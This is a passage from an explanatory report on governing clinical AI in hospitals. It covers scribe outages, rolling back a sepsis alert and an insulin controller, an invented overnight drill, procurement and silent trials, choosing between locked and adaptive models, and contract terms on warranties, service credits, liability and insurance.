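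Tully and colleagues did not measure harm to patients, but cyberattacks provide some evidence of it. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites a study of people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were taken to hospitals near one under attack. Survival with a good neurological outcome fell from 40% to 4.5%. Losing a single AI tool would probably do far less harm, because an attack can disable a whole hospital and send its patients elsewhere.

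### Outages of AI scribes in 2026

Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Dragon Copilot are ambient scribes. In February 2026, note processing failed because of changes to Azure OpenAI, the cloud service behind the products, and engineers rolled the changes back. Pingoru's *Nuance incident* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's notice, lists a duration of almost five days. According to its first update, however, processing had already resumed, so the interruption may have been much shorter. IsDown's *Outage in Dragon (US)* (2026) lists the incident as minor, but that rating may not reflect the effect on a doctor with a full clinic.

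Two later incidents show how much the effect of a failure depends on the way a hospital uses the product. In April, some customers using DAX/Dragon Copilot with Epic received summaries late during a problem that took about six days to fix, according to IsDown's *DAX/Dragon Copilot for Epic Impact* (2026). In August, a power failure at a data centre caused about 7.7 hours of disruption. IsDown's *Possible DAX/Dragon Copilot Impact* (2026) reports that users of the standalone product couldn't open their summaries but could still record and dictate. Hospitals that used it inside their records system still received summaries, though parts of the display failed. Both accounts are AI-generated summaries of Microsoft's notices, so their details are less certain than those in an incident report.

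During an outage, continuing to record is a good fallback for an AI scribe because it can draft the note later. Delay is a bigger problem for a sepsis score, which may be useless if it arrives eight hours late.

### Rollback, learning and restart

Staff should find out what failed before they roll anything back. If a laboratory feed has stopped, an earlier version of the sepsis model won't receive the results either. A rollback sent over the network can't reach a computer that won't start.

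Rolling back a model restores one approved version for everyone but leaves each patient's learned settings in place. Those settings have to be restored separately, and someone has to choose the date to restore from. Suppose the insulin controller's tubing starts to leak on 1 June, and the wearer discovers it on 15 June. The settings saved on 14 June reflect two weeks of learning from false information, so the clinician should restore those from 31 May. If the wearer has started a new drug since then, the clinician should also check that the restored settings still suit them.

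The controller should not learn from data recorded during the leak, the car crash or the surgery, or in the hours afterwards while manually injected insulin is still active. It should keep that data for the investigation.

It is less clear whether the sepsis supplier should retrain its model on records from an outage. These records could be useful because the alert wasn't there to prompt early treatment, which can make a true alert look false. But manual screening also leads to early treatment, and staff may enter paper results late. If a nurse takes a temperature at 03:00 and types it in at 07:00, the model may learn the wrong order of events. The supplier should exclude records with missing or uncertain times and label the rest.

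Fewer people should be able to restart a system than to stop it. For the sepsis alert, the supplier should explain the fault, hospital IT staff should test the repair, and a named doctor should authorise the restart. The wearer of the insulin controller can restart it after replacing a faulty sensor and entering any doses given manually. After an unexplained overdose, a clinician should use the maker's findings to decide whether to restart the controller.

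### A drill at 02:00

Suppose the invented hospital has 600 inpatients when a new version of the sepsis alert goes live at 02:00. The new version misreads lactate, so its scores are too low. Every 15 minutes, the system also scores a test patient, a fictitious record with obvious sepsis.

| Time | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The faulty version goes live | Nobody has noticed yet |
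| 02:15 | The test patient gets a low score | The system schedules a repeat |
| 02:20 | The repeat fails, and the system hides all scores, shows a warning and pages the staff on call | The system |
| 02:25 | The duty manager takes the alert out of service and calls the supplier | Duty manager, without needing permission |
| 02:35 | Every ward has confirmed the message by phone | Ward nurses |
| 02:35–03:20 | Staff screen all inpatients by hand, starting with the sickest | Ward nurses |
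| 03:05 | The supplier restores the previous version, with its scores still hidden | Supplier's engineer |
| 03:25 | The restored version passes on the test patient and 20 stored cases | Hospital IT |
| 03:35 | The alert restarts | Doctor on call authorises it |
| 03:40 | The system has rescored all patient data since 02:00 and listed anyone it should have flagged | The system |
| 04:10 | A doctor has examined every patient on the list | Doctor on call |

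The review has to happen that night, because a patient with untreated sepsis can't wait for the monthly audit. It must include patients who have since moved wards or gone home. In the 100 minutes before 03:40, a working alert would have flagged about 1.25 patients on average, 0.37 of them with sepsis. If nobody had noticed the fault for a week, the hospital would have lost about 126 alerts, 37 of them true. Detecting the fault quickly therefore matters much more here than saving ten minutes on the rollback.

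At three minutes per patient, one round of manual screening takes 30 hours of nurses' time, or 45 minutes each for 40 nurses. Repeating it every four hours would take 180 hours a day. The hospital could manage that for one night but probably not after a cyberattack, when downtime averages more than 24 days, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. For a long outage, it would need a plan that screens the highest-risk patients most often. It should also run the drill with the network switched off, so that staff can't see warnings on their screens and the supplier can't send the earlier version.

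## How hospitals weigh a guarantee before buying

A hospital has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. That is the time for the hospital to find out whether it needs the system, whether an adaptive version is worth the extra work, and whether its own staff could tell if the supplier failed to meet a guarantee.

### The clinical need

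The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US coalition of health care organisations and their suppliers, advises hospitals to define the problem and consider solutions without AI before they evaluate any product. Suppose a hospital finds that its sepsis treatment is late mostly because antibiotics take two hours to reach the ward after diagnosis. A sepsis alert can't shorten that delay. If nurses are missing early cases, an alert may help, and the hospital should record how many cases staff find now and how quickly. NHS England's *A buyer's guide to AI in health and care* advises that a performance figure is meaningful only when compared with current practice.

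The council sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and puts AI-controlled insulin pumps at the top level, "critical". The sepsis alert is harder to place, because decision support counts as medium risk if clinicians make the final decision, while AI-driven triage counts as high. High is the safer choice, since the medium level relies on people to catch the errors and nobody reviews the patients whom the alert fails to flag. A supplier may still argue for medium because a nurse decides what to do about each alert.

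### Whether to consider an adaptive product

Adaptation is useful only if patients, equipment or practice are going to change. The hospital can estimate how much such changes matter by running a locked model on stored records from several past years, with the same alert threshold. Suppose the model flags 82% of sepsis cases from 2023, 80% from 2024 and 78% from 2025. With about 2,400 cases a year, each figure is uncertain by less than two percentage points, so the decline is probably real. If it continues, the hospital can expect the locked model's detection rate to fall by about two points a year.

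A steady result would be less informative, because past records can't predict a sudden change. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a chapter of an online book, cites research on how the COVID-19 pandemic quickly altered the patients, treatments and record-keeping that clinical models had learned from. A hospital that tested a model on its records from 2017 to 2019 would have had no warning of this. The buying team should also list the changes it knows about, such as a new laboratory analyser or a planned cancer unit.

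### The supplier's evidence

NHS England tells buyers to ask for tests on data the model has not seen, to check which alert threshold each figure is based on, and to speak to other organisations that use the product. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the non-profit Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance suggests also asking whether the supplier will tune or test the product on a sample that represents the buyer's setting.

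For an adaptive product, the hospital needs the results of every past release, because an average can hide a decline. Suppose six successive releases of the sepsis alert had sensitivities of 86%, 85%, 83%, 80%, 79% and 79%. The supplier could truthfully advertise an average of 82%, but the hospital would be installing a version with 79%. If the order were reversed, the average would be the same, but the hospital would be installing a version with 86%. The supplier should also disclose any release it had to withdraw and how long that release was in use.

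### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of an independent test contradicting a supplier's figures is the first widely used version of the Epic sepsis model. According to *Evaluation and Monitoring*, the model's reported AUROC was about 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of health systems had installed it before anyone published an independent validation. Researchers at Michigan Medicine published one in 2021 and found an AUROC of 0.63, about the same as a much simpler severity score already in use. In that study, mentioned earlier, the model detected a third of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

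Version 2 did better in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. Michigan took part in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. At the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity, about 87% of version 2's alerts at Michigan were false. It therefore detected many more cases than the earlier version, with a similar share of false alerts. The real gain may be smaller because the later study left out many early cases. The two Boston studies described earlier gave weaker results, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.62 under stricter scoring.

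Rejecting version 2 today because of the 0.63 figure is the same mistake as buying version 1 because of the 0.83 figure. Neither figure measures how the version on offer performs on the buying hospital's own patients.

### The silent trial

The cheapest way for a hospital to measure how the system performs locally is to test it on stored records, but these can be more complete than live ones. For example, a stored lactate result may carry the time of the blood draw, although the alert would have received the result 40 minutes later. In a silent trial, the system runs on live data and nobody on the ward sees its output. The hospital learns whether the data feeds work, how many alerts each shift would get, and how many would be false. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) places the silent trial after local validation and before a small pilot.

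The silent trial is also the last chance to measure the alert before the treatment it prompts distorts the results. At the invented hospital, a three-month trial would include about 600 sepsis cases and measure sensitivity to within about three percentage points. A small hospital with ten cases a month would have only 30 in the same period and could measure sensitivity only to within about 14 points. It would need 20 months to collect 200 cases, and a supplier that retrains every quarter would have replaced the model six times by then. A small hospital can use a silent trial to check the data feeds and count the alerts, but it needs pooled results from similar hospitals to judge sensitivity.

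A silent trial of any length can't show how clinicians will respond to alerts. Suppose the alert flags 160 of 200 patients with sepsis, but nurses have already started treating 120 of those 160. Showing the alert could then have brought treatment forward for at most 40 patients. The trial doesn't show how many of those 40 the nurses would have treated sooner, or whether they would have watched other patients less closely because no alert appeared. Only a pilot with visible alerts can measure those effects. A trial from March to May is also weak evidence of how the system will perform in winter or after its next release.

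Before a silent trial, the hospital has to decide whether anyone will look at the scores while patients are still on the ward. If a researcher notices a high score and warns the nurses, the trial is no longer silent. If nobody looks, a patient whom the system flagged may go untreated. Waiting until discharge to look at the scores is reasonable as long as usual care continues and nobody yet knows whether the alert works.

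A silent trial is of little use for the insulin controller. If the controller calculates 2 units and the pump delivers 1, the next glucose reading reflects the 1 unit, so the controller's later calculations don't show what would have happened if it had been in control. The trial can test the sensor connection and count how often the controller would have reached its dose limits. A clinic has to rely on clinical trials and a supervised start with each wearer for evidence about glucose control.

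### How many hospitals test locally

The University of Minnesota reported on 2,425 US hospitals that answered the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. In the 2024 survey, the figures were 82% and 74%, but much of the apparent increase comes from including hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The share that tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

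In a 2023 survey, about 79% of hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from the company that supplies their records system, according to MedTech Dive. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher margins or belonged to a health system.

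In the 2024 survey, small and independent hospitals lagged behind others in checking their predictive AI models. The table gives the share of hospitals with predictive AI that checked all or most of their models. Critical access hospitals are very small and far from any other hospital.

| Type of hospital | Tested accuracy | Tested bias | Monitored after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
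| Member of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |

Critical access hospitals were also more likely than other hospitals to use models from their records supplier (90% against 77%), so the hospitals with the greatest need to check the supplier's claims do so less often.

Even the better figures may overstate how much testing hospitals do. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and 15% of those with predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. The survey question covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could count a test at a large hospital in the same group. It also didn't cover retesting after updates, so a hospital that tested its sepsis alert once, five releases ago, could give the same answer as one that tests every release.

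Solaiman states that most hospitals worldwide have no AI committee. In the 2024 US survey, 66% of hospitals with predictive AI named a dedicated committee or task force as responsible for evaluating it.

Hospital leaders may also be wary of systems that act without supervision. *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025) describes a November 2025 survey in which they considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes care. The survey is weak evidence here because a vendor released it and because adaptive systems are not necessarily autonomous. The sepsis alert, for example, adapts but leaves every decision to clinicians.

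### What buyer guides and accreditors ask about updates

| Guidance | What to settle about updates |
|---|---|
| NHS England | How the supplier updates the product and its data feeds, and what it will do if performance drifts beyond a margin the buyer accepts |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | How the people who monitor the tool will hear about changes that may need an unplanned performance check |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council | Advance notice of changes, joint validation with the supplier, and a new validation after updates |

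NHS England's question about drift is the most useful for judging a guarantee, because the buyer chooses the acceptable margin of drift. A supplier that answers "we monitor for drift" hasn't said how much drift it will tolerate. NHS England also tells buyers to ask whether the supplier expects to receive data to improve its model, since this may count as a clinical investigation and need separate approval. A hospital that wants the sepsis supplier to retrain on local records has to settle whether this needs approval before it buys.

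Parts of the NHS's *A buyer's guide to AI in health and care* (2025) are out of date. The government lists its publication date as 30 January 2025, but the guide describes changes to UK device marking in January 2021 as still to come. A buyer can use the guide's questions but should look up the current device rules elsewhere.

Following the advice on testing updates would take a lot of work. *Healthcare AI Supply Chains Need Lifecycle Risk Control* describes a process in which the hospital reviews each update, tests it outside the live system, and checks its security settings and performance before approving it. With quarterly retraining, the hospital would do this 12 times in a three-year contract.

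Accreditation covers the hospital's procedures. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI in 2026. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that the certification assesses areas such as governance, monitoring and validation, and does not certify individual AI products. So a certified hospital can still buy a poor sepsis alert, and a supplier can't use its customers' certificates as evidence that its product is accurate. CHAI (2026) published playbooks to help hospitals prepare, with separate parts on managing AI over its lifetime and dealing with suppliers. URAC, another accreditation organisation, was preparing its own health care AI accreditation in 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI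 Best Practices, Certification* (2025).

### The reviewers and the capacity to monitor

| Reviewer | Questions about any system | Further questions about an adaptive one |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Does it find patients whom staff miss, early enough to help? | Will staff learn which errors are new after an update? |
| Safety | What happens to patients when it is wrong or stops? | How soon would the hospital notice a bad release, and can it go back? |
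| IT | Do the data arrive on time, and is the system secure? | Is there a separate place to test each release? |
| Legal | Does the authorisation cover this use, and who is liable for errors? | Which changes can the supplier make without asking? |
| Finance | What is the full cost, including staff time? | What will it cost to test every release until the contract ends? |

Each reviewer can approve the purchase assuming someone else will test the updates. The clinical reviewer may expect IT to do it, while IT only confirms that the new version runs. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said more than one person or group was responsible for evaluating predictive AI. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to discuss who will monitor the tool during contracting. The hospital should go further by naming one person to monitor it and giving that person enough paid hours to do so.

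If two clinicians each review 200 sepsis cases per release, at ten minutes a case, four releases a year take about 267 hours of their time. A hospital that can't spare those hours can't tell whether the supplier is meeting a promised performance floor, and should give that promise little weight.

CHAI acknowledges that community health centres often have limited IT, small compliance teams and little negotiating power, and suggests they explore shared services with their peers. Ten small hospitals that each see ten sepsis cases a month would together have 300 cases a quarter, enough for a useful test of each release. The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers small and rural organisations a minimum set of questions, which saves time but doesn't replace a test.

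### Two offers compared

Suppose two suppliers bid for a three-year contract at the invented hospital. The first offers a locked model with a sensitivity of 78%, which the hospital has verified on its own patients. The second offers an adaptive model that has averaged 82% at other hospitals, and promises that it will not fall below 74%. Both models cost the same and have a specificity of 90%. The hospital expects 7,200 sepsis cases during the contract.

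| Outcome | Average sensitivity | Cases missed in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Locked, no drift | 78% | 1,584 |
| Locked, losing 2 points a year | 75% | 1,800 |
| Locked, losing 4 points a year | 72% | 2,016 |
| Adaptive, at its advertised average | 82% | 1,296 |
| Adaptive, only slightly better than the locked model | 79% | 1,512 |
| Adaptive, at its floor throughout | 74% | 1,872 |

Without drift, the adaptive model could miss anywhere from 288 fewer cases than the locked one to 288 more. If the locked model loses two points of sensitivity a year, as the test on past records suggested, the range is from 504 fewer to 72 more. If it loses more than about 2.7 points a year, the adaptive model would miss fewer cases even if it never rose above its guaranteed floor. These comparisons assume that the supplier keeps its promise, since the contract can't prevent the real sensitivity from falling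 below the floor.

The 82% figure also needs checking because it comes from other hospitals. The fairest test is to run both models in the same silent trial. If the adaptive model reaches only 79% in that trial, most of its advantage depends on the locked model getting worse.

Monitoring costs can change the result. Suppose the hospital would spend $60,000 a year checking the locked model and $150,000 checking the adaptive one, a difference of $270,000 over three years. With drift of two points a year and 82% for the adaptive model, the extra spending is about $540 for each extra case flagged. With no drift and 79% for the adaptive model, it is $3,750.

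Whether the extra monitoring is good value depends on how much harm a missed case causes. Suppose nurses would have found three in four of the 504 extra flagged patients themselves, and the other 126 would have gone undetected. If one in 20 of those 126 would have died because of the delay, the monitoring prevents about six deaths, at roughly $43,000 per death prevented. Few hospitals would consider that too expensive. For a model that predicts missed appointments, the same monitoring would probably cost more than the errors it prevented.

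A small hospital with ten sepsis cases a month would get a different answer. Over three years it would have only 360 cases, and the adaptive model would flag about 25 more of them than the locked model. At the same monitoring cost, each extra case flagged would cost more than $10,000, so the hospital should choose the locked model unless it can share the monitoring work.

### Predictability or adaptation

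A locked model is more predictable because the software in use is the same software that was tested. Staff can learn where it fails, and any decline from drift is usually gradual, which gives the hospital time to notice. A bad release of an adaptive model affects every patient from the day it arrives. In a quarter with 600 sepsis cases, an adaptive model at its floor of 74% sensitivity would miss 156, compared with 132 for a locked model at 78%. The hospital may accept lower average performance to avoid such a quarter, particularly if it couldn't detect the problem until the quarter was over. Solaiman similarly points out that an adaptive device may produce outputs nobody expected when the regulator approved it.

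The argument for adaptive models is that a locked model's performance can fall even though its software doesn't change. *Evaluation and Monitoring* points out that the model then keeps producing predictions with the same apparent confidence. Many hospitals would miss a slow decline, since only 38% of independent hospitals with predictive AI monitor all or most of their models. But a hospital that doesn't monitor its models won't notice a bad update to an adaptive one either, so it would do better to buy a locked model and pay for one proper test a year.

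The hospital in this invented example has enough cases and staff to test each release, and its past records suggest steady drift. It should buy the adaptive model if it performs at least as well as the locked one in the silent trial and the contract lets the hospital stay on the old version when a release fails its test. Otherwise, it should buy the locked model and set a date to replace it. At a loss of two points a year, the locked model would fall to 74%, the adaptive model's floor, after two years.

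## Contract terms and remedies

The hospital needs a contract that lets it stay on the old version of the sepsis alert when a release fails its test, defines failure, and provides a remedy. A supplier's standard terms may include none of these provisions, so the hospital should bring its own wording. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026) has 59 pages drafted from the customer's side, with fallback positions. It is meant for companies of any type, so a hospital still has to add the clinical terms.

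### From a promise to a clause

A supplier's promise to maintain a sensitivity of at least 75% is enforceable only if the contract also states which patients count, which records supply the cases, who calculates the sensitivity, and over what period.

Measuring sensitivity quarterly rather than monthly makes false breaches much less likely. As in a staged release, an alert with a true sensitivity of 80% has about a 3% chance of flagging fewer than 150 of 200 cases, which would put its measured sensitivity below 75% for the month. Over 36 months, the chance of at least one such false breach is roughly 70%. With quarterly results from 600 cases each, it is under 2% for the whole contract. The parties can therefore use the measured quarterly figure to decide whether the supplier owes money. The hospital shouldn't wait a quarter to protect patients, so flagging fewer than 150 of the first 200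 cases after a release can trigger a rollback without any payment.

The hospital and the supplier both have an interest in the result, whichever of them calculates it. One solution is for the hospital's clinicians to decide which patients had sepsis, and for the supplier to have ten working days to object. An independent clinician, named in the contract, then reviews only the disputed cases. A few cases can decide whether the supplier meets the guaranteed minimum sensitivity. If the alert flagged 444 of 600 patients with sepsis, its sensitivity was 74% and the supplier has missed the minimum. If the reviewer finds that 12 of the missed patients never had sepsis, the figure becomes 444 of 588, or 75.5%, and the supplier has met it.

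A cure period is the time a supplier has to correct a breach before the customer may end the contract. Thirty days is common in software contracts. If sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%, the alert will miss 20 more patients in those 30 days. The cure period should therefore delay only termination, and the supplier's duty to roll back should apply immediately.

### Notice, testing and refusal of updates

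The hospital needs about 30 days to collect 200 sepsis cases in a silent trial of a new release, and perhaps two weeks to review them, so 45 days is a reasonable notice period. Urgent safety fixes need a shorter notice period. The supplier should deliver security fixes separately from changes to the model, so that the hospital can accept one without the other.

Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* (2026) recommends a warranty that updates will not materially reduce existing functionality unless the law requires it. The warranty is useful but vague, because a release could lose five percentage points of sensitivity and still have all its functions. Epstein Becker Green's checklist goes further by including customer approval rights for significant algorithm changes. For an adaptive system, "significant" could cover any release that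 can give a different output for the same input.

A hospital's right to refuse a release is worth little if the supplier stops supporting the old version a week later. If the supplier releases a version every quarter and supports each one for 12 months after replacing it, it may have to maintain five versions at once, so it will probably want a shorter support period or a higher price. The contract should state which promises still apply to a hospital that refuses a release. An authorised change control plan still limits what the supplier may release, whatever the hospital agrees to.

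Refusing a software release also carries a legal risk. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients alleged that the hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. A hospital that refuses a release should record its test results and reasons.

### Logs, incidents and training data

After a failure, the hospital may need evidence that only the supplier has. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, points out in the firm's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance* that developers often hold the system logs and performance data that would explain what happened. The contract should give the hospital a copy of each score with its time, inputs, threshold and model version. It should also require the supplier to report serious faults it learns of at other hospitals, because this hospital may be running the same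 version.

Many suppliers want to use customers' data for purposes beyond the service. When a supplier retrains an alert on new hospital records, the hospital can permit that retraining and nothing else, since banning all training would defeat the alert's purpose. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in its June 2026 advice on health care contracts, suggests that the restriction also cover de-identified data, usage data and outputs.

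The parties should agree before signing on what will happen to the data. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* warns that, without explicit terms, clinics commonly find they can't retrieve data they fed into a company's training pipeline. Deleting the records doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, so the contract must specify whether the supplier may keep using that model.

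### The credit calculation

Suppose a release lowers the alert's specificity from 90% to about 84%. Among the 3,800 patients a month without sepsis, false alerts rise from 380 to 600. If staff spend 15 minutes on each one, the cost of the extra alerts is

220 × 15 minutes = 55 hours

55 hours × $60 = $3,300 a month.

The contract pays a service credit of $2,000, which is 10% of a hypothetical monthly fee of $20,000. This leaves the hospital $1,300 short and does not improve the alert. The supplier may save money by not fixing the fault. If a repair costs $60,000, that equals 30 months of credits to this hospital. If all 12 of the supplier's hospitals have the fault and the same clause, the credits total $24,000 a month and match the cost of the repair in two and a half months.

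A credit of $15 for each extra false alert would cover the staff time spent on it. No similar calculation works for a patient the system fails to flag. The credit goes to the hospital, and its size depends on the software fee. The patient isn't a party to the contract and gets nothing from it, and a larger credit wouldn't reverse organ damage or death. A clause that makes credits the hospital's only remedy is dangerous because it could stop the hospital from recovering what it has to pay an injured patient.

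### Other remedies

| Remedy | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Service credit | Returns part of the fee | Leaves the fault in place |
| Correction at the supplier's cost | Repairs the fault | May take weeks or fail |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version within hours | Doesn't reverse drift |
| Termination | Frees the hospital from a failing product | Leaves it without an alert until it finds another |
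| Indemnity | Pays for claims by other people, such as patients | Depends on exclusions, caps and the supplier's funds |
| Insurance | Provides money to pay an indemnity | Has its own exclusions and limits |

For most clinical faults, rollback and correction matter more than money. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes "retraining windows", in which the supplier must update or retrain a model within a fixed time. The contract should require the supplier to restore the promised performance, since a supplier can retrain on schedule and produce a model that is no better. The same article describes a customer's right to suspend the system immediately, even if the supplier disagrees, and a requirement to run it in parallel until tests show that it works. If the supplier caused the fault, the hospital shouldn't pay fees during the suspension.

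The contract needs a clear trigger for termination. Otherwise, a supplier could miss the floor, correct the fault within the cure period and miss the floor again the next quarter without giving the hospital grounds to terminate. A simple rule is to allow termination after two missed quarters in any four. The hospital will also need its logs and local settings, and continued service while it installs a replacement.

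### What suppliers' contracts contain

The best figures on AI contracts come from outside health care. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts, to compare AI suppliers' contracts with those for online software in general.

| Term | AI contracts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier caps its liability | 88% | 81% |
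| Supplier warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Supplier commits to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Supplier claims rights to data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Mack describes the contracts as a sampling and doesn't say how many there were, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Liability caps are common in both groups. The groups differ more in their warranties, where even a promise that the product will match the supplier's own documentation is rare.

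Public terms for generative AI are even weaker. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined the terms of six services as of 6 November 2025. All six allowed the provider to change the service without notice, and none described the service's quality. The study considered the terms from a consumer's position, and a hospital may be able to negotiate better ones.

Restrictions on use can also remove protection that a contract appears to give. *Regulating the drafting fiction* reports that Ontario's guidance on AI scribes warns about suppliers that disclaim use in "high-risk contexts", because health care is usually high risk. A clinic that accepts such a term could be outside the permitted use from its first consultation.

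How much a hospital can change these terms depends on its size and how much the supplier needs the sale. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) that hospitals had a strong bargaining position because many suppliers wanted to sell, often in exchange for patient data. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers now ask for performance warranties and liability tied to outcomes. Suppliers resist some of these terms but are slowly becoming more willing to accept them for critical tasks. A small clinic buying a standard subscription may be unable to negotiate them.

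### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give public hospitals a free starting point for contracts. The clauses are a working document, not an official position. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* notes that private organisations can use them too.

Several clauses would help the buyer of a sepsis alert. The supplier must test the system in the buyer's environment if asked. It must keep the system compliant throughout the contract and immediately correct any failure to comply. It may use the buyer's data only to perform the contract, unless an annex allows other uses. The buyer can audit the supplier, set a reasonable deadline for repairs and publish the conclusions. The buyer pays for the audit but does not have to pay for the supplier's time if the audit finds a breach.

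The clauses are less suited to planned retraining. They allow one audit per calendar year, or an audit in relation to any "Substantial Modification". That term excludes changes foreseen in the supplier's first conformity assessment, so four planned retrainings a year would trigger no extra audits. The duty to carry out a new conformity assessment depends on the same definition. A buyer of an adaptive system should add a right to inspect the test results for every release.

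The largest gap concerns accuracy. The supplier must achieve "an appropriate level", but the annex that should define it contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. Sanchez-Graells, who studies public procurement, calls the accuracy article "an empty shell" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, and argues that only the few highly skilled buyers who least need the clauses could fill in the annexes well. The criticism is fair, but the clauses on audit and data are still useful to buyers who can write their own performance schedules.

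The indemnity is also narrow, covering claims about intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights, but not a claim that a missed alert injured a patient. When the Commission published the first edition in 2023, it warned that the clauses leave liability, payment and acceptance to the main contract.

A contract can allocate tasks and liability between the parties, but it can't change who counts as the provider under the AI Act, because the law assigns that role based on the facts (*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, 2026). A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties even if its contract calls it a customer.

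### Who is liable when a patient is harmed

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries involving AI or other software. Few concerned AI, and some were unrelated to health care.

The clinician's legal position is the most settled. US courts generally judge a malpractice claim by what other specialists would have done, so a doctor isn't automatically protected by following the software or negligent for rejecting it. If a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert and the patient dies, a court would ask whether the dismissal was reasonable given the patient's condition. The log would show that the doctor was warned, so a short record of the reason for the dismissal could matter.

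In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), screening software gave a mistaken "normal" result for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The physicians relied on that result, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the allegation that they should have questioned the result or reached the right decision themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer because the licence gave physicians the final decision and because the developer was not a health care provider under state law.

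A clause that gives clinicians the final decision can weaken a claim against the supplier. Morgan Lewis recommends such a clause because doctors should keep control of treatment. Mello advises hospitals to use their contracts to avoid disclaimers that shift liability to users. A contract can meet both aims by giving clinicians the final decision and stating that this does not release the supplier from responsibility for defects in its software.

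The developer's liability is much less settled. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a medication system's defective interface had misled physicians. In a case outside medicine, a court dismissed design claims on the ground that algorithms aren't products. Federal law can also block state injury claims over certain FDA-reviewed devices. Even when a claim can proceed, the patient usually has to identify a specific design defect, which is hard with a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect. By contrast, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

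Much of the remaining debate is about what the law should be. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem* argues that clinicians risk liability if they follow unusual but personalised AI advice, and so are encouraged to use AI only to confirm their own decisions. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* proposes shifting responsibility to the supplier once a design or update defect is demonstrated, and using a no-fault fund to cover the remaining cases. A hospital and supplier could divide responsibility this way by contract, but the patient could still sue the clinician.

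### Indemnity and insurance

An indemnity is a promise to pay for someone else's losses, usually from third-party claims. Mello and Guha suggest that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. Morgan Lewis lists more specific causes, including design defects, faulty connections to the records system, poor data from the hospital, and the supplier's failure to deliver an update or warning.

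Failures often have overlapping causes. An alert might miss a patient because a retrained model relies more heavily on lactate and the hospital's laboratory feed was late. The contract can divide the loss in proportion to each party's contribution, but working out those contributions will require the logs.

ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that suppliers often exclude outputs from the indemnity, particularly if the customer has customised or fine-tuned the model. This exclusion could remove most of the protection for an adaptive product, because a hospital that chose its alert threshold and supplied records for retraining might have "customised" the model by using it as intended. The contract should state that normal setup and agreed retraining don't count as customisation.

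A hold-harmless clause can protect the supplier instead of the hospital by requiring the hospital to cover claims against the supplier. If the clause applies to all clinical use, the hospital might have to pay for an injury that a faulty software release caused.

If the supplier caps its liability at 12 months' fees, it will pay the hypothetical hospital at most $240,000. On a $2 million injury claim, the hospital or its insurer would have to pay the remaining $1.76 million. Foley & Lardner's *5 Key Contracting Considerations for Digital Health Companies Working with AI Vendors* warns that fee-based caps are especially risky for cheap tools that handle a lot of sensitive data. The parties can exclude patient-safety claims from the cap or set a higher cap for them.

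A small supplier may not have the money to honour a higher liability cap, so the hospital should require it to carry insurance. Morgan Lewis suggests cover for malpractice claims, technology errors and cyber incidents. Many such policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, and a patient may sue years later, so the supplier should keep its cover for some time after the contract ends. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* advises clinicians to check their own policies for exclusions too.

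### When the product runs on another company's model

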